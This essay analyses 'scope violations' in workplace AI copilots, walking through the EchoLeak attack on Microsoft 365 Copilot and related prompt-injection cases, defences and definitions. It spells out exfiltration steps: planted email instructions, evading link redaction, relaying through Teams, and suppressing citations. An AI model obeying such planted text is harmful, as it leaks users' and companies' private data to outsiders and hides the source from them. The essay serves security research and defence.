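# Scope violations in retrieval-augmented copilots as a vulnerability class

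## How a copilot builds an answer, and what EchoLeak showed

A workplace copilot is an assistant built on a large language model (LLM). It answers a user's questions using their mail, files, chats and connected services, which it accesses with that user's permissions. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft office programs, is a prominent example. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of a security flaw in the product, reports that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024.

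A model's training does not cover a company's internal affairs, so the copilot searches the user's data for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), makes the answers far more useful. It also puts text by many authors, including outsiders who merely sent an email, in the same input.

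In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a way to exploit that mixture. A single email to an employee could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send private company data to an outside server, without the employee clicking anything. The researchers called the attack EchoLeak and the technique behind it an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted input causes a model to use private data in a way the user did not authorise. The attack relied on the ordinary steps a copilot takes to answer a question.

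### One question, step by step

Suppose an employee opens Copilot in a browser and types "What is our parental leave policy?" The question goes first to the orchestrator, the program that manages the work around the model. Microsoft says the orchestrator also coordinates safety checks and logs the exchange.

Before calling the model, Copilot searches Microsoft Graph, the common interface to an organisation's Microsoft 365 data. Microsoft calls this step grounding. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), published by Aim's research team, lists the user's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chat history among the searchable data. In current versions of Copilot, the user can turn grounding on or off with a button labelled Work IQ.

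The search combines a keyword index, which finds items that contain the words of the question, with a semantic index, which finds items with a similar meaning. For the semantic index, software converts each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get vectors that lie close together. The search then returns the stored texts whose vectors are nearest to the question's. Microsoft gives the example of a user looking for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work, where the search also includes words such as "elated" and "amazed". In the same way, the question about parental leave could reach a document that mentions only maternity and paternity pay. Ranking also depends on signals about the user and the people close to her at work.

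Suppose the search returns four passages that all match the question well: a page of the staff handbook, an HR email about a recent change, the employee's message to her manager giving a due date, and an email from an outside firm that advises on benefits. Copilot then combines the system instructions, the question, the chat history and the retrieved passages into the context, which is everything the model receives in one call. Microsoft calls the result a grounded prompt. The model processes it as one continuous text and generates an answer from all of it.

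The last step, display, can send data to an outside server, though it looks the most harmless. The model writes the answer as plain text with light formatting marks for headings, links and images (a notation called Markdown), and the application turns those marks into part of a web page. If the page contains an image, the browser immediately fetches it from the server in the image's address. That address can include extra text, which the server's owner can read in the logs.

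### What the permission check covers

Copilot applies permissions at the search step. Microsoft describes the queries as "security trimmed", meaning the results leave out any item the signed-in user could not open herself. If a colleague's salary letter is in a folder she cannot open, the letter never enters the context. Administrators can narrow the selection further with sensitivity labels and data-loss-prevention rules. EchoLeak did not break this protection.

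The permission check determines whether a given user may read a given item, but not whether the author of one passage may influence what the model does with another. The benefits adviser has no right to see the employee's message about her due date. Before copilots, this hardly needed enforcing, because the text of one email could not act on the rest of the mailbox. Inside the context, the adviser's text and the private message both shape the same answer. For four passages, Copilot performs four permission checks, but the permission system has no rule for any of the twelve ordered pairs in which one passage might affect the use of another.

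The adviser's email passes the check because the adviser sent it to the employee, which means she may read it and Copilot may retrieve it. After that, Copilot selects only by relevance. Routinely discarding outside mail would not be sensible, because much of what an employee needs to know comes from customers, suppliers and advisers.

Microsoft points out that permissions also limit the damage of an attack, since someone who steers Copilot can reach only what the user can reach. That is correct, but an outside attacker starts with no access to the user's data and could gain access to everything the user can open. For a senior executive, that may include a large part of the company's confidential business.

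### Instructions planted in retrieved text

One passage can affect how a model uses another because developers train LLMs to follow instructions written in ordinary language, and the models cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from sentences in a retrieved document. An attacker can therefore write instructions into content that a model will later read. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for this attack.

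Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues observed that retrieval lets an attacker work without direct access to the system, by leaving text where the system will find it. They compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, and they demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built on GPT-4. They listed email as one delivery route and described a possible attack in which an assistant that reads the user's mail follows instructions in an email, reads personal data and sends it out. They also mentioned Microsoft 365 Copilot among the products then arriving on the market. Their paper was published more than two years before Aim disclosed EchoLeak, which fit the same outline.

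Microsoft's own name for the technique is a cross-prompt injection attack, or XPIA, which Microsoft distinguishes from manipulated prompts that the user types directly.

To steal data rather than just spoil an answer, the attacker also needs an exfiltration channel, which is any route by which data leaves the organisation's control. Microsoft (2025) lists several in describing its defences. An image address can carry data out when the browser loads the picture. A link can do the same, but only if the user clicks on it. An assistant with tools may be able to write the data somewhere public, such as an open code repository. Even a tool that transmits no text can leak one bit of data if the attacker can observe whether the assistant used it, with use standing for one and non-use for zero.

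Microsoft says it blocked the image route after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that used it, and then took similar steps against certain untrusted links. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. An attacker targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot therefore had to find a gap in defences built to prevent this kind of theft.

### The EchoLeak chain

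EchoLeak began with an email from outside the company. Ravia and his colleagues worded its instructions as advice to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI system. Microsoft's XPIA classifier, a filter trained to catch injected instructions before they reach the model, did not block the message. Such a message is hard to single out because business email is full of instructions to its readers.

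The email then stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about something else. The researchers wanted the search system to retrieve it for as many questions as possible, so they wrote a long message that the system would divide into passages, and repeated the instructions under several headings on staff matters. One heading was about leave of absence, so an employee asking about parental leave would have been a likely victim.

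Once retrieved, the instructions told the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and add it to a web address belonging to the attacker. Copilot's link redaction was meant to remove links to outside sites before the user could click on them, but it recognised the usual notation for a link and missed a less common one. The same gap applied to images, which load without a click.

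A content security policy, which lists the servers from which the browser may load a page's images, was meant to block requests to unknown servers. The attacker's server was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on a browser's behalf was. So the browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server using an address that contained the private data.

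Copilot also normally cites its sources, which would have given the employee a chance to notice an odd email among them. The planted text included an instruction not to refer to the email, and the model did not cite it.

These safeguards failed for different reasons. Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which lower the odds of an attack, from deterministic ones, which can guarantee that a particular attack will not succeed. The classifier is probabilistic, so occasional misses are to be expected. Link redaction and the content security policy applied fixed rules, which guarantee nothing about cases they don't cover. The redaction rules omitted one notation, and the policy trusted one relay. The naming of sources depended on the model that the attacker was steering. None of the four safeguards addressed the middle step, in which an outsider's text determined what happened to the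 employee's private data.

### Disclosure, and disagreement about its weight

Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to the Microsoft Security Response Center. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and discovered further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the full repair, which Microsoft made on its own servers, to the same month. The flaw was disclosed on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. In its advisory, Microsoft called it "AI command injection" and classed it as critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was very long for such a repair and attributed the delay partly to the problem's novelty.

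Microsoft told Goldman that it had dealt with the issue before any customers were affected and that customers did not need to do anything. Aim knew of no victims either. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that an attack worked on a real product, as confirmed by Microsoft, which had to repair it, but not that anyone used it to steal data. Aim had a commercial interest in the subject because it sells protection against such attacks.

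EchoLeak was "zero-click" in the sense that the victim did not have to open the email or click on a link. The victim did have to use Copilot in the normal way, on a topic close enough to the email's headings. Ravia's account and Microsoft's technical documentation agree that retrieval follows a question from the user. Goldman instead describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background, which suggests that the message could take effect as soon as it arrived. Ravia reports that the email surfaced for questions on various topics but gives no figure for how often.

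The two companies describe the amount of data at risk very differently, but both descriptions fit the mechanism. Ravia writes that the chain could leak anything in the model's context, including the entire chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from the user's files. Microsoft's *Security considerations when adopting AI tools*, written after the repair, refers to "limited data" that could escape "in certain conditions". One model call exposes only what is in that call's context, and a question about parental leave would not normally bring in the plans for a merger. But the context also includes the chat history, and an email retrieved again for a later question could leak different material.

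Not everyone regards the attack as new in kind. The software developer Willison (2025), writing on the day of disclosure, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, all of which combined access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Ravia makes a narrower claim of novelty, that earlier demonstrations needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious document or could extract only tightly restricted data, and that EchoLeak had neither limitation. That claim seems fair, and it doesn't contradict Willison's point. Gruss himself traced the problem to the design, telling Goldman that agents use trusted and untrusted data "in the same 'thought process'".

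### A later check on the sender

In July 2026 Microsoft began previewing an optional rule that does take account of who wrote a message. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026), the service compares the sender's domain (the part of the address after the @ sign) with the organisation's registered domains, and Copilot ignores every message from elsewhere, including those already in the mailbox. General availability is due in late January 2027. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that by early August 2026 Microsoft had also added protection against prompt injection to one of its paid email security plans.

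With the rule in force, Copilot would exclude both the benefits adviser's email and an attacker's from its answer about parental leave. The loss of useful information is considerable, and Office 365 IT Pros suggest that companies might apply the rule only to likely targets such as executives. The rule also separates internal from external mail only roughly. Mail from a sister company counts as external even if the two companies have formally linked their Microsoft 365 systems, while an outsider's message forwarded by a colleague would presumably count as internal because the colleague is the sender. Under the rule, Copilot can only ignore a message completely or place it in the context, where it can influence how Copilot uses everything else.

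## What counts as a scope violation

Aim's report on EchoLeak introduces the term "LLM scope violation". Ravia defines it as a case where an attacker's instructions in an untrusted input make the model "attend to trusted data in the model's context" without the user's explicit consent. He connects this to the principle of least privilege, the computer security rule that a person or program gets only the access a task requires. In his terms, an email from outside the organisation is "underprivileged", data from inside is privileged, and the email should not be able to relate to the data.

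This describes EchoLeak well but works less well as a test for other incidents, because its key words fit either too many cases or too few.

### Problems with the definition

Ravia treats "untrusted" as meaning "from outside the organisation", the same distinction that Microsoft's optional rule on external senders uses. This is a rough proxy, because a disgruntled colleague counts as trusted and a well-meaning one can paste a stranger's text into a shared file. It works even worse for judging which data is privileged. For example, an email from the company's outside lawyers advising on a dispute may be the most confidential item in the mailbox. If an attacker's email made Copilot leak that advice, Ravia's test would class both messages as underprivileged because both came from outside, and the leak would not count as a scope violation. The test should be whether the attacker has the right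 to read the advice, which the company's boundary doesn't settle.

The definition also requires instructions, but an attacker can steer a model without giving any. In August 2026 Johann Rehberger got Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to unpack an archive and run ordinary-looking code, which then loaded a hostile file from the archive. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, first treated this as prompt injection, then accepted a reader's objection that the model had never followed a planted instruction. He now considers it closer to a "confused environment" attack. A copilot could make a similar mistake if an outsider's email falsely stated that the company's auditors had a new address. The statement contains no command, but a draft with the accounts attached might go to that address.

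"Attend" causes the most trouble, because it has a technical meaning in a transformer, the type of neural network behind current LLMs. To choose each new word of an answer, the network gives every earlier piece of text a relevance score and turns the scores into weights. If the scores are s₁ to sₙ, the weight of piece j is

weight of j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

An exponential is always greater than zero, so in the standard design every piece gets some weight. To simplify, suppose each of the four passages in the parental-leave example is a single piece, and their scores are 4, 3, 1 and 0. Their weights would be about 70%, 26%, 3% and 1%. The employee's private message gets some weight whether or not an attacker wrote one of the other passages. So on the technical reading, a model attends to trusted data whenever its context contains any.

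Ravia presumably meant "attending" in the everyday sense of picking something out and using it. This is sensible to forbid but hard to observe, because the model keeps no record of whose wishes led it to use a passage. In October of that year, Willison (2025) quoted a text about current models which states that "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges", a token being a word or part of a word. Developers do wrap text in tags that show whether it came from the system, the user or the model itself, but according to Willison, Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models could not reliably distinguish these roles and that a text's style heavily influenced them.

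Explicit consent has a different defect. It is nearly always missing, even when the answer is harmless, so its absence cannot identify the harmful answers. The employee who asked about parental leave never told Copilot to read the message about her due date. Copilot found the message by relevance, as it should. Where a program does ask for consent, the user's click is weak evidence of a decision. Willison describes a study published by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid developers each saw one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic was arguing for a feature that replaces such prompts, but if the figure is even roughly right, most people will give explicit consent to an attack.

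Finally, Ravia's definition does not mention the release of data. It would apply even if a planted instruction made Copilot find a secret and show it only to the user, and nobody learnt anything they shouldn't know. Later writers include the release of data. Reddy and Gujral explain the term as tricking an AI into violating its trust boundary and leaking internal data. *The Chronos Vulnerability* (Narayan, Singh and Baskar, 2026) describes an AI that violates the scope for which it was originally trusted in order to reveal internal data.

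Leaving the leak out of the definition has some merit, though. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all such flaws, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. That fix would end the violation if the definition required a leak, but under Ravia's wording the violation continues, because an outsider's text can still direct what the model does with the user's data.

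### A stricter version

Under a tighter definition, a scope violation occurs when untrusted input changes which privileged data a model uses, or where that data goes, beyond what the user's request authorises. Input is untrusted if someone outside the user's trust domain could have written or altered it. A trust domain is a set of people, data and components that one policy treats as equally trusted. Data is privileged if whoever wrote or altered the untrusted input is not allowed to read it. The lawyers' advice is therefore privileged in relation to the attacker, wherever it came from.

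The definition compares two runs of the same request r, one with the untrusted text u and one with a harmless text u₀ of the same kind. Let F(r, u) be the set of flows that result from running r with u, where each flow pairs a privileged item with a destination. Let A(r) be the collection of sets of flows that the request allows. Then u causes a scope violation if F(r, u₀) belongs to A(r) and F(r, u) does not.

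In the parental-leave example, if the email is harmless, data from the private message goes only to the answer on the employee's screen. With the EchoLeak email, the data also goes to the attacker's server. The question "What is our parental leave policy?" doesn't allow that under any reading, so the email has caused a violation. If the data had gone to the wrong place even with the harmless email, the cause would be something else, perhaps a model error or a badly set permission.

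An LLM's answers vary from run to run, so a tester would compare how often each flow occurs over many runs. It is also easier to check where data was sent than how it was used. A server log records that a request went out, but a tester has to infer whether a private passage shaped an answer.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (August 2026) comes close to this version. It places the violation where untrusted retrieved content can control a component that has both the authority to retrieve confidential data and an unrestricted way to send data out. This identifies systems in which an attack could succeed, whereas the stricter definition identifies the attack itself, including attacks that fail to get data out.

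The stricter definition's weak point is A(r), which nobody writes down. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there. Common sense fills the gap when a request is narrow. In a post that Willison quotes in *Prompt injection* (2025), Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, contrasted asking a browser agent to add ingredients to a shopping cart with asking it to review one's emails and "take whatever actions are needed". Almost any use of the mailbox falls within the second request, so the stricter definition offers the least protection when users delegate broadly. Labels recording who may read each item could supply part of A(r), but they don't record what the user wanted.

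### Five hard cases

**A biased summary.** Suppose a supplier hides a line in an email asking for a flattering summary, and the user asks Copilot to summarise that email. The summary misleads her, but no private data is involved. This is still prompt injection, which OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, defines broadly in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* to cover prompts that alter a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. The biased summary is not a scope violation on the stricter version. On Ravia's wording, the result depends on how one reads "attend".

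With a small change, the case becomes a violation under the stricter version. Suppose the user asks for a comparison of suppliers, and the email makes Copilot leave out an internal memo about late deliveries. Nothing leaks, but an outsider has changed which privileged data the model uses. Ravia's wording seems to miss this case, because the model attends to too little trusted data.

Suppose a customer emails to ask what 200 desks would cost, and a salesperson tells Copilot to draft a reply. Copilot opens the internal price list, which the customer isn't allowed to see, and finds a list price of £400 and a lowest acceptable price of £310. This case fits Ravia's definition except that there is no attacker. The email comes from outside and asks for something, and the model uses trusted data without the salesperson's explicit agreement. But Copilot can't rely on the email to reveal the sender's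 intentions, because an honest customer and a dishonest one might send identical emails. Ravia's broader statement, that an outside email should not relate to inside data, would rule out the reply altogether.

Under the stricter version, the salesperson's request authorises a draft that quotes £400 but not one that reveals £310, even if the customer asks for the lowest price. The two figures are in different cells of the same spreadsheet, so ordinary file permissions cannot separate them.

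**A colleague's hostile document.** An analyst hides instructions in a shared planning file, hoping that the finance director's copilot will copy salary figures into it. Under the stricter version, this is a scope violation because the analyst isn't allowed to read the figures. Ravia's definition could also include it, since untrusted input doesn't have to be external, but his explanation of "underprivileged" excludes it.

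In July 2026, Willison reported an attack by Håkon Måløy on Copilot for Word. Hidden instructions in a source document made Copilot change the text it was drafting and copy the instructions into the new document, which could then pass them on. After one round, the instructions are in a file that a trusted colleague produced in good faith, so internal authorship is weak evidence that a document is safe. Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix, and Willison found no mitigation that covered the full class of attack. As Willison describes it, the attack corrupts documents without extracting anything, so it is a scope violation only where the changes draw on privileged data or suppress it.

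**An over-shared layoff plan.** In a fictional TikTok sketch by Kyler Cheatham, an employee asks Copilot for help with her performance goals and learns from a confidential restructuring document that her job may end in February. People Matters reports that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the AI security company Zenity, told Fortune his firm had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had access to it. Copilot's permission check does not prevent such disclosures when outdated sharing settings or overly large groups have given employees access by mistake.

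Neither version of the definition includes this case, because no untrusted input steers the model. The permissions are at fault, since they would also have let a patient employee find the plan with an ordinary search.

The word "scope" can be confusing here because *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) uses "RAG Scope and Authorization Failures" for retrieval that exceeds the user's own authorisation, which can happen without an attacker. A Copilot bug from early 2026 could also be mistaken for a scope violation. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that Copilot summarised messages in users' Sent and Drafts folders despite confidentiality labels that should have excluded them. Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. The bug broke an administrator's rule, but no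 outsider influenced what happened to the data.

Some copilots accept a question as part of a web address, so clicking the link submits the question from the user's account. If an attacker writes the link, the attacker's text arrives where the user's own words normally go, and someone might argue that the user consented by clicking. Under the stricter definition, "the user's request" therefore has to mean words that the user wrote or knowingly adopted. If it meant whatever appears in the prompt box, the attacker's text would count as the user's authorisation. A user who clicks a link has not adopted text she never read, so the case is a scope violation if the prompt makes the copilot use private data in a way she did not ask for.

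### The argument for a separate name

Ravia concedes that EchoLeak is best classified as indirect prompt injection, part of OWASP's LLM01, but argues for finer divisions within that category.

His starting point is that the current category is too broad. That seems right, since OWASP's definition covers both a flattering summary and the theft of a mailbox, which need different fixes. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", complains that many developers think it means a user tricking a chatbot into saying something embarrassing, so they ignore it as irrelevant. A name that referred to the user's data might be harder to misread. But the meanings of new names also drift. By July 2026, Narayan and colleagues were attributing scope violations to an agent's inability to distinguish the user's prompts from retrieved context, a description that fits indirect prompt injection in general.

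Ravia then argues that attacks like EchoLeak are inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect because the planted text can pass for instructions meant for a human reader. Good support for this came in October 2025 from *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Milad Nasr and 13 colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt their methods over many attempts. According to Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

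The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. Willison describes a public challenge in which people sent an AI assistant about 6,000 emails trying to make it reveal a secret, and all failed. He also reports that none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in Claude Code, in a test that Anthropic commissioned. Rehberger published his archive attack later that month, reporting an 80% success rate. Models have evidently become better at ignoring planted instructions, but that does not help much when the attack contains none. Willison credits the improvement to AI companies' general training against injection, which did not depend on a separate name for scope violations.

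Ravia concludes that because detection is difficult, defenders need runtime guardrails, filters that monitor a system while it works, and that these should look for specific techniques. He offers as one candidate the "core red flag" in the EchoLeak email, a reference to information outside the scope of the email itself. A filter that searched for such references would raise false alarms, because business correspondence is full of them, including the customer's request for a price. It would also miss attacks like the false notice about the auditors' address, which need not refer to any other document.

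The argument ends with an analogy to an older flaw, the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold and the excess overwrites whatever lies next to it. In the kind Ravia calls a stack overflow, the block is on the stack, which also holds the return address, where the program will continue after the current function ends. An attacker who overwrites that address can take control of the program. A stack canary is a secret random value placed between the block and the return address, so an attacker who writes straight through memory cannot reach the address without changing the canary. The program checks the canary just before the function ends and stops if it has changed.

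Stack canaries work because an overflow has to cross a known place in memory, which the program can check with little computation. Ravia holds that having a name for stack overflows was extremely important in developing canaries, but he gives no history to support this, and the layout of memory is a simpler explanation for their success. A copilot's context has no such place to check, because an attack need not disturb anything between the outsider's email and the private message. The closest counterpart is a sink, a point where data takes effect or leaves, such as a link in the answer or a saved file. A useful check there would need to establish whose text had influenced the data and who may receive it.

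The work that uses the new name has not yet produced a comparable defence. Ravia writes that Aim has developed a real-time guardrail that protects all AI agents and RAG applications against scope violations, but he describes neither its design nor any test of it. He adds that existing public guardrails do not stop the new threat, so his argument for the name is also an argument for buying Aim's product. The distinction may still be a good one, but the claim that it leads to better protection needs independent evidence. Willison gives a reason for caution when he calls a 95% detection rate a failing grade in web security.

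Reddy and Gujral match defences to the steps of EchoLeak and list four against the scope violation: tagging external text in the prompt, using only internal sources by default, restricting the format of answers, and asking a person to approve the use of external content. The match is theoretical, since they ran no experiments, and the measures are general. For tagging, they cite a 2024 paper on spotlighting. According to a chart that Willison reproduces, the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues defeated spotlighting 99% of the time, while fixed attacks defeated it 28% of the time.

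### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison regarded EchoLeak as a variant of known attacks and thinks the pattern needs no name of its own. He points out that LLMs have never been able to take into account where a token came from once everything is in one input. He prefers the term "lethal trifecta", which he applied to EchoLeak on the day it was disclosed and explained at length five days later. Willison argues that a system is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could control, and a way to communicate with the outside. He advises users to avoid the combination entirely.

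The trifecta describes a system, whereas a scope violation is an event. A developer can therefore check for the trifecta before any attack takes place, and without deciding what a user's request authorised. This makes the trifecta much easier to use but less precise, since a copilot that handles the customer's price enquiry perfectly has the same three features as one that is about to leak the mailbox.

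Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design limit. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state (for example, by deleting a file or making a payment) or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent's actions must be subject to human approval or another reliable check.

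Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot that receives a spam message containing instructions to forward the user's mail. The developer could let Email-Bot read only messages from trusted senders, run it without access to private data, or require a person to check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient before it is sent. Each choice breaks the attack at a different point but limits what the assistant can do for the user.

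Willison welcomed the rule because the trifecta covers only data theft, while an agent with tools can do damage without stealing anything. He later objected to Meta's diagram, which marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state as "safe", and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". According to Willison, Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, explained that access to any sensitive system counts towards the limit, whether or not it holds private data.

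The table compares how the four approaches treat the hard cases.

| Case | Ravia's definition | Stricter version | Willison's trifecta | Meta's Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased summary, no private data used | Depends on the meaning of "attend" | Excluded | Excluded, as nothing is stolen | Outside its aims |
| Price lookup for a customer | Excluded if the customer is honest | Excluded unless the draft reveals too much | All three features present | Permitted if a person approves the reply |
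| Colleague's hostile document | Included by the wording, excluded by the explanation | Included if it steers data the colleague may not read | Included if the data can reach the colleague | Included if colleagues' text counts as untrustworthy |
| Over-shared layoff plan | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded, as there is no attacker's text | Outside its aims |
| Prompt inside a clicked link | Included unless the click counts as consent | Included if it misuses private data | Included if there is a way out | Included if the agent can send data or change state |

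Meta sets the limits in two of these rows. It says the rule does not guard against lower-consequence results such as misinformation in an agent's response, and it lists excessive privileges among the threats that need other protection.

Both design rules depend on knowing every way data can leave the system. If the Rule of Two had existed in early 2025, a careful designer might well have concluded that Microsoft 365 Copilot complied with it. Copilot handled untrusted email and private data, but it could not send mail without the user's approval, and its filters were supposed to block requests to outside servers. The link notation that the filters missed and the Teams relay unintentionally gave Copilot the third property, a way to send data out. Under the stricter definition, a fault existed even without those gaps, because an outsider's email could determine which of the employee's private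 data Copilot selected.

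## Comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases that developers can now prevent reliably. If prompt injection worked the same way, a similar fix would remove most scope violations too.

### Control and data in one channel

Both attacks exploit in-band signalling, in which commands travel through the same channel as the content they control. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gives early payphones as an example. When a caller hung up, the phone sent the switch a 2,600 Hz tone on the same line as the conversation. The switch responded to the tone whatever its source, so anyone who played it into the handset could make free calls. Phone companies eventually separated the two channels, which prevented callers from issuing commands by playing sounds.

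SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose a company's website lets visitors look up employees by surname but shows only those who have agreed to be listed. The program pastes the visitor's text between two quotation marks:

`SELECT name, phone FROM staff WHERE listed = 1 AND surname = 'Okafor'`

A visitor who types `x' OR 'a'='a` turns this into a different command:

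`SELECT name, phone FROM staff WHERE listed = 1 AND surname = 'x' OR 'a'='a'`

The visitor's first apostrophe ends the surname early, so the database treats the rest of the input as part of the command. SQL evaluates AND before OR, and 'a' equals 'a' for every employee, so the visitor gets everyone's number, listed or not.

The repair is a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the surname will go:

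`SELECT name, phone FROM staff WHERE listed = 1 AND surname = ?`

The database parses this text, meaning that it works out the grammatical structure of the command, before it sees what the visitor typed. The visitor's text then fills the one empty slot. The database looks for someone whose surname is literally `x' OR 'a'='a` and finds nobody. If T(q, v) is the structure of the command that the database runs for a template q and a value v, then

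T(q, v) = T(q) for every possible v

The guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, because the database doesn't need to recognise an attack.

### The NCSC's argument

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned developers not to expect a similar repair for prompt injection. The warning came from David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He is the centre's technical director for platforms research, and his argument runs as follows:

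1. An LLM only predicts the next token from the text so far, which reaches it as a single stream.
2. Nothing in that stream is inherently an instruction or inherently data.
3. An LLM therefore has no equivalent of the parameterised query, and developers can reduce the risk of prompt injection but not eliminate it.

He writes that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection. He advises developers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", limit the damage it can do, and avoid using an LLM where they cannot accept the remaining risk. He fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when SQL was a core part of many websites but most of them did not yet have protection.

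The argument that a model has no distinction between instructions and data because it receives both in a single stream is weaker than it looks. A database also receives characters, none of which is inherently a command, and its parser distinguishes commands from data. A developer could likewise label every token, and the model would still be predicting the next token. The argument depends on the claim that no label can control a model's behaviour as reliably as a parser controls a database, which experiments can test.

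### Measuring the separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a way to measure how well a model keeps the two apart. They take a task s, some data d and a short extra instruction x, called the probe. They run the model g once with the probe in the task and once with the probe in the data, and compare the results:

separation = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

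Here D measures the difference between two distributions of answers. A model that simply glued its two inputs together would score zero.

Nobody can compute D over all possible answers, so the practical score uses probes whose answer contains a known word, called the witness. In one example, the task is to judge the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the answer, the model has carried out the probe. Among the cases where the witness appears when the probe is in the task, the score is the share where it disappears when the probe is moved to the data.

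On 9,160 test items, nine models of the time scored between 13% and 73%. A prompt explaining which part was data raised GPT-4's score from 21% to 95%, but GPT-4 had helped write the test items, and it still carried out hundreds of probes that it should not have. For the seven other models that the team could modify, further training raised the average score from 38% to 96%. However, it also lowered the share of probes they carried out when they were supposed to, from 68% to 50%.

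A high score can also be a sign of a weak model. Gemma-2B had the best score before any treatment, but it carried out only 37% of the probes when they were part of the task. The probes are also harmless questions, so a good score is only weak evidence that a model would resist a skilled attacker. A parameterised query would get a perfect score on any such test by construction.

### Marking text by its source

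Developers can build on the markers that already show a chat model where each piece of text comes from. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues compared the LLMs of the time to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, with unrestricted access to the machine. They proposed ranking the sources of text and training models to obey the higher-ranking source when instructions conflict. Chen and colleagues report that OpenAI used the scheme in GPT-4o mini.

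Such training makes the markers worth attacking. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model gives text more influence if the surrounding software wrongly puts it under a privileged marker.

Even correct markers may have little effect inside the model. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical web passages in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to recognise the marker from the model's internal activity, so the classifier could learn only the marker's effect on that activity. They then applied the classifier to user-written text that they had marked as tool output. On average, it gave a probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, that the text came from the user, and at most 20% that it came from a tool.

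They also tried 1,000 times to get an agent to upload a private file, using the same planted command each time but varying the words around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. The team probed four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may behave differently.

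Spotlighting, a technique from Microsoft, changes the untrusted text rather than the model. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes three versions: putting delimiters around the text, inserting a marker throughout it, or encoding it in a form the model can still read. The system instructions then tell the model to treat such text only as data.

Google tried a defense that inserted a special token every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. The tokens were meant to show the model where the text came from, but *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that they worked mainly by breaking the attack's wording into unfamiliar pieces.

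### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

Chen and colleagues designed StruQ to resemble a parameterised query. The application supplies its instructions and data separately, and a front end joins them with reserved separator tokens. The front end also deletes those tokens from the data so that an attacker cannot forge the boundary. It can guarantee this because it is ordinary code.

The other part is learned. The researchers fine-tuned a model on examples whose data contained extra instructions and whose correct answers ignored them. Handwritten attacks then succeeded less than 2% of the time. Against Llama, an attack that used the model's gradients to search for effective strings still succeeded 58% of the time, down from 97%. The researchers say the system is not yet fully secure.

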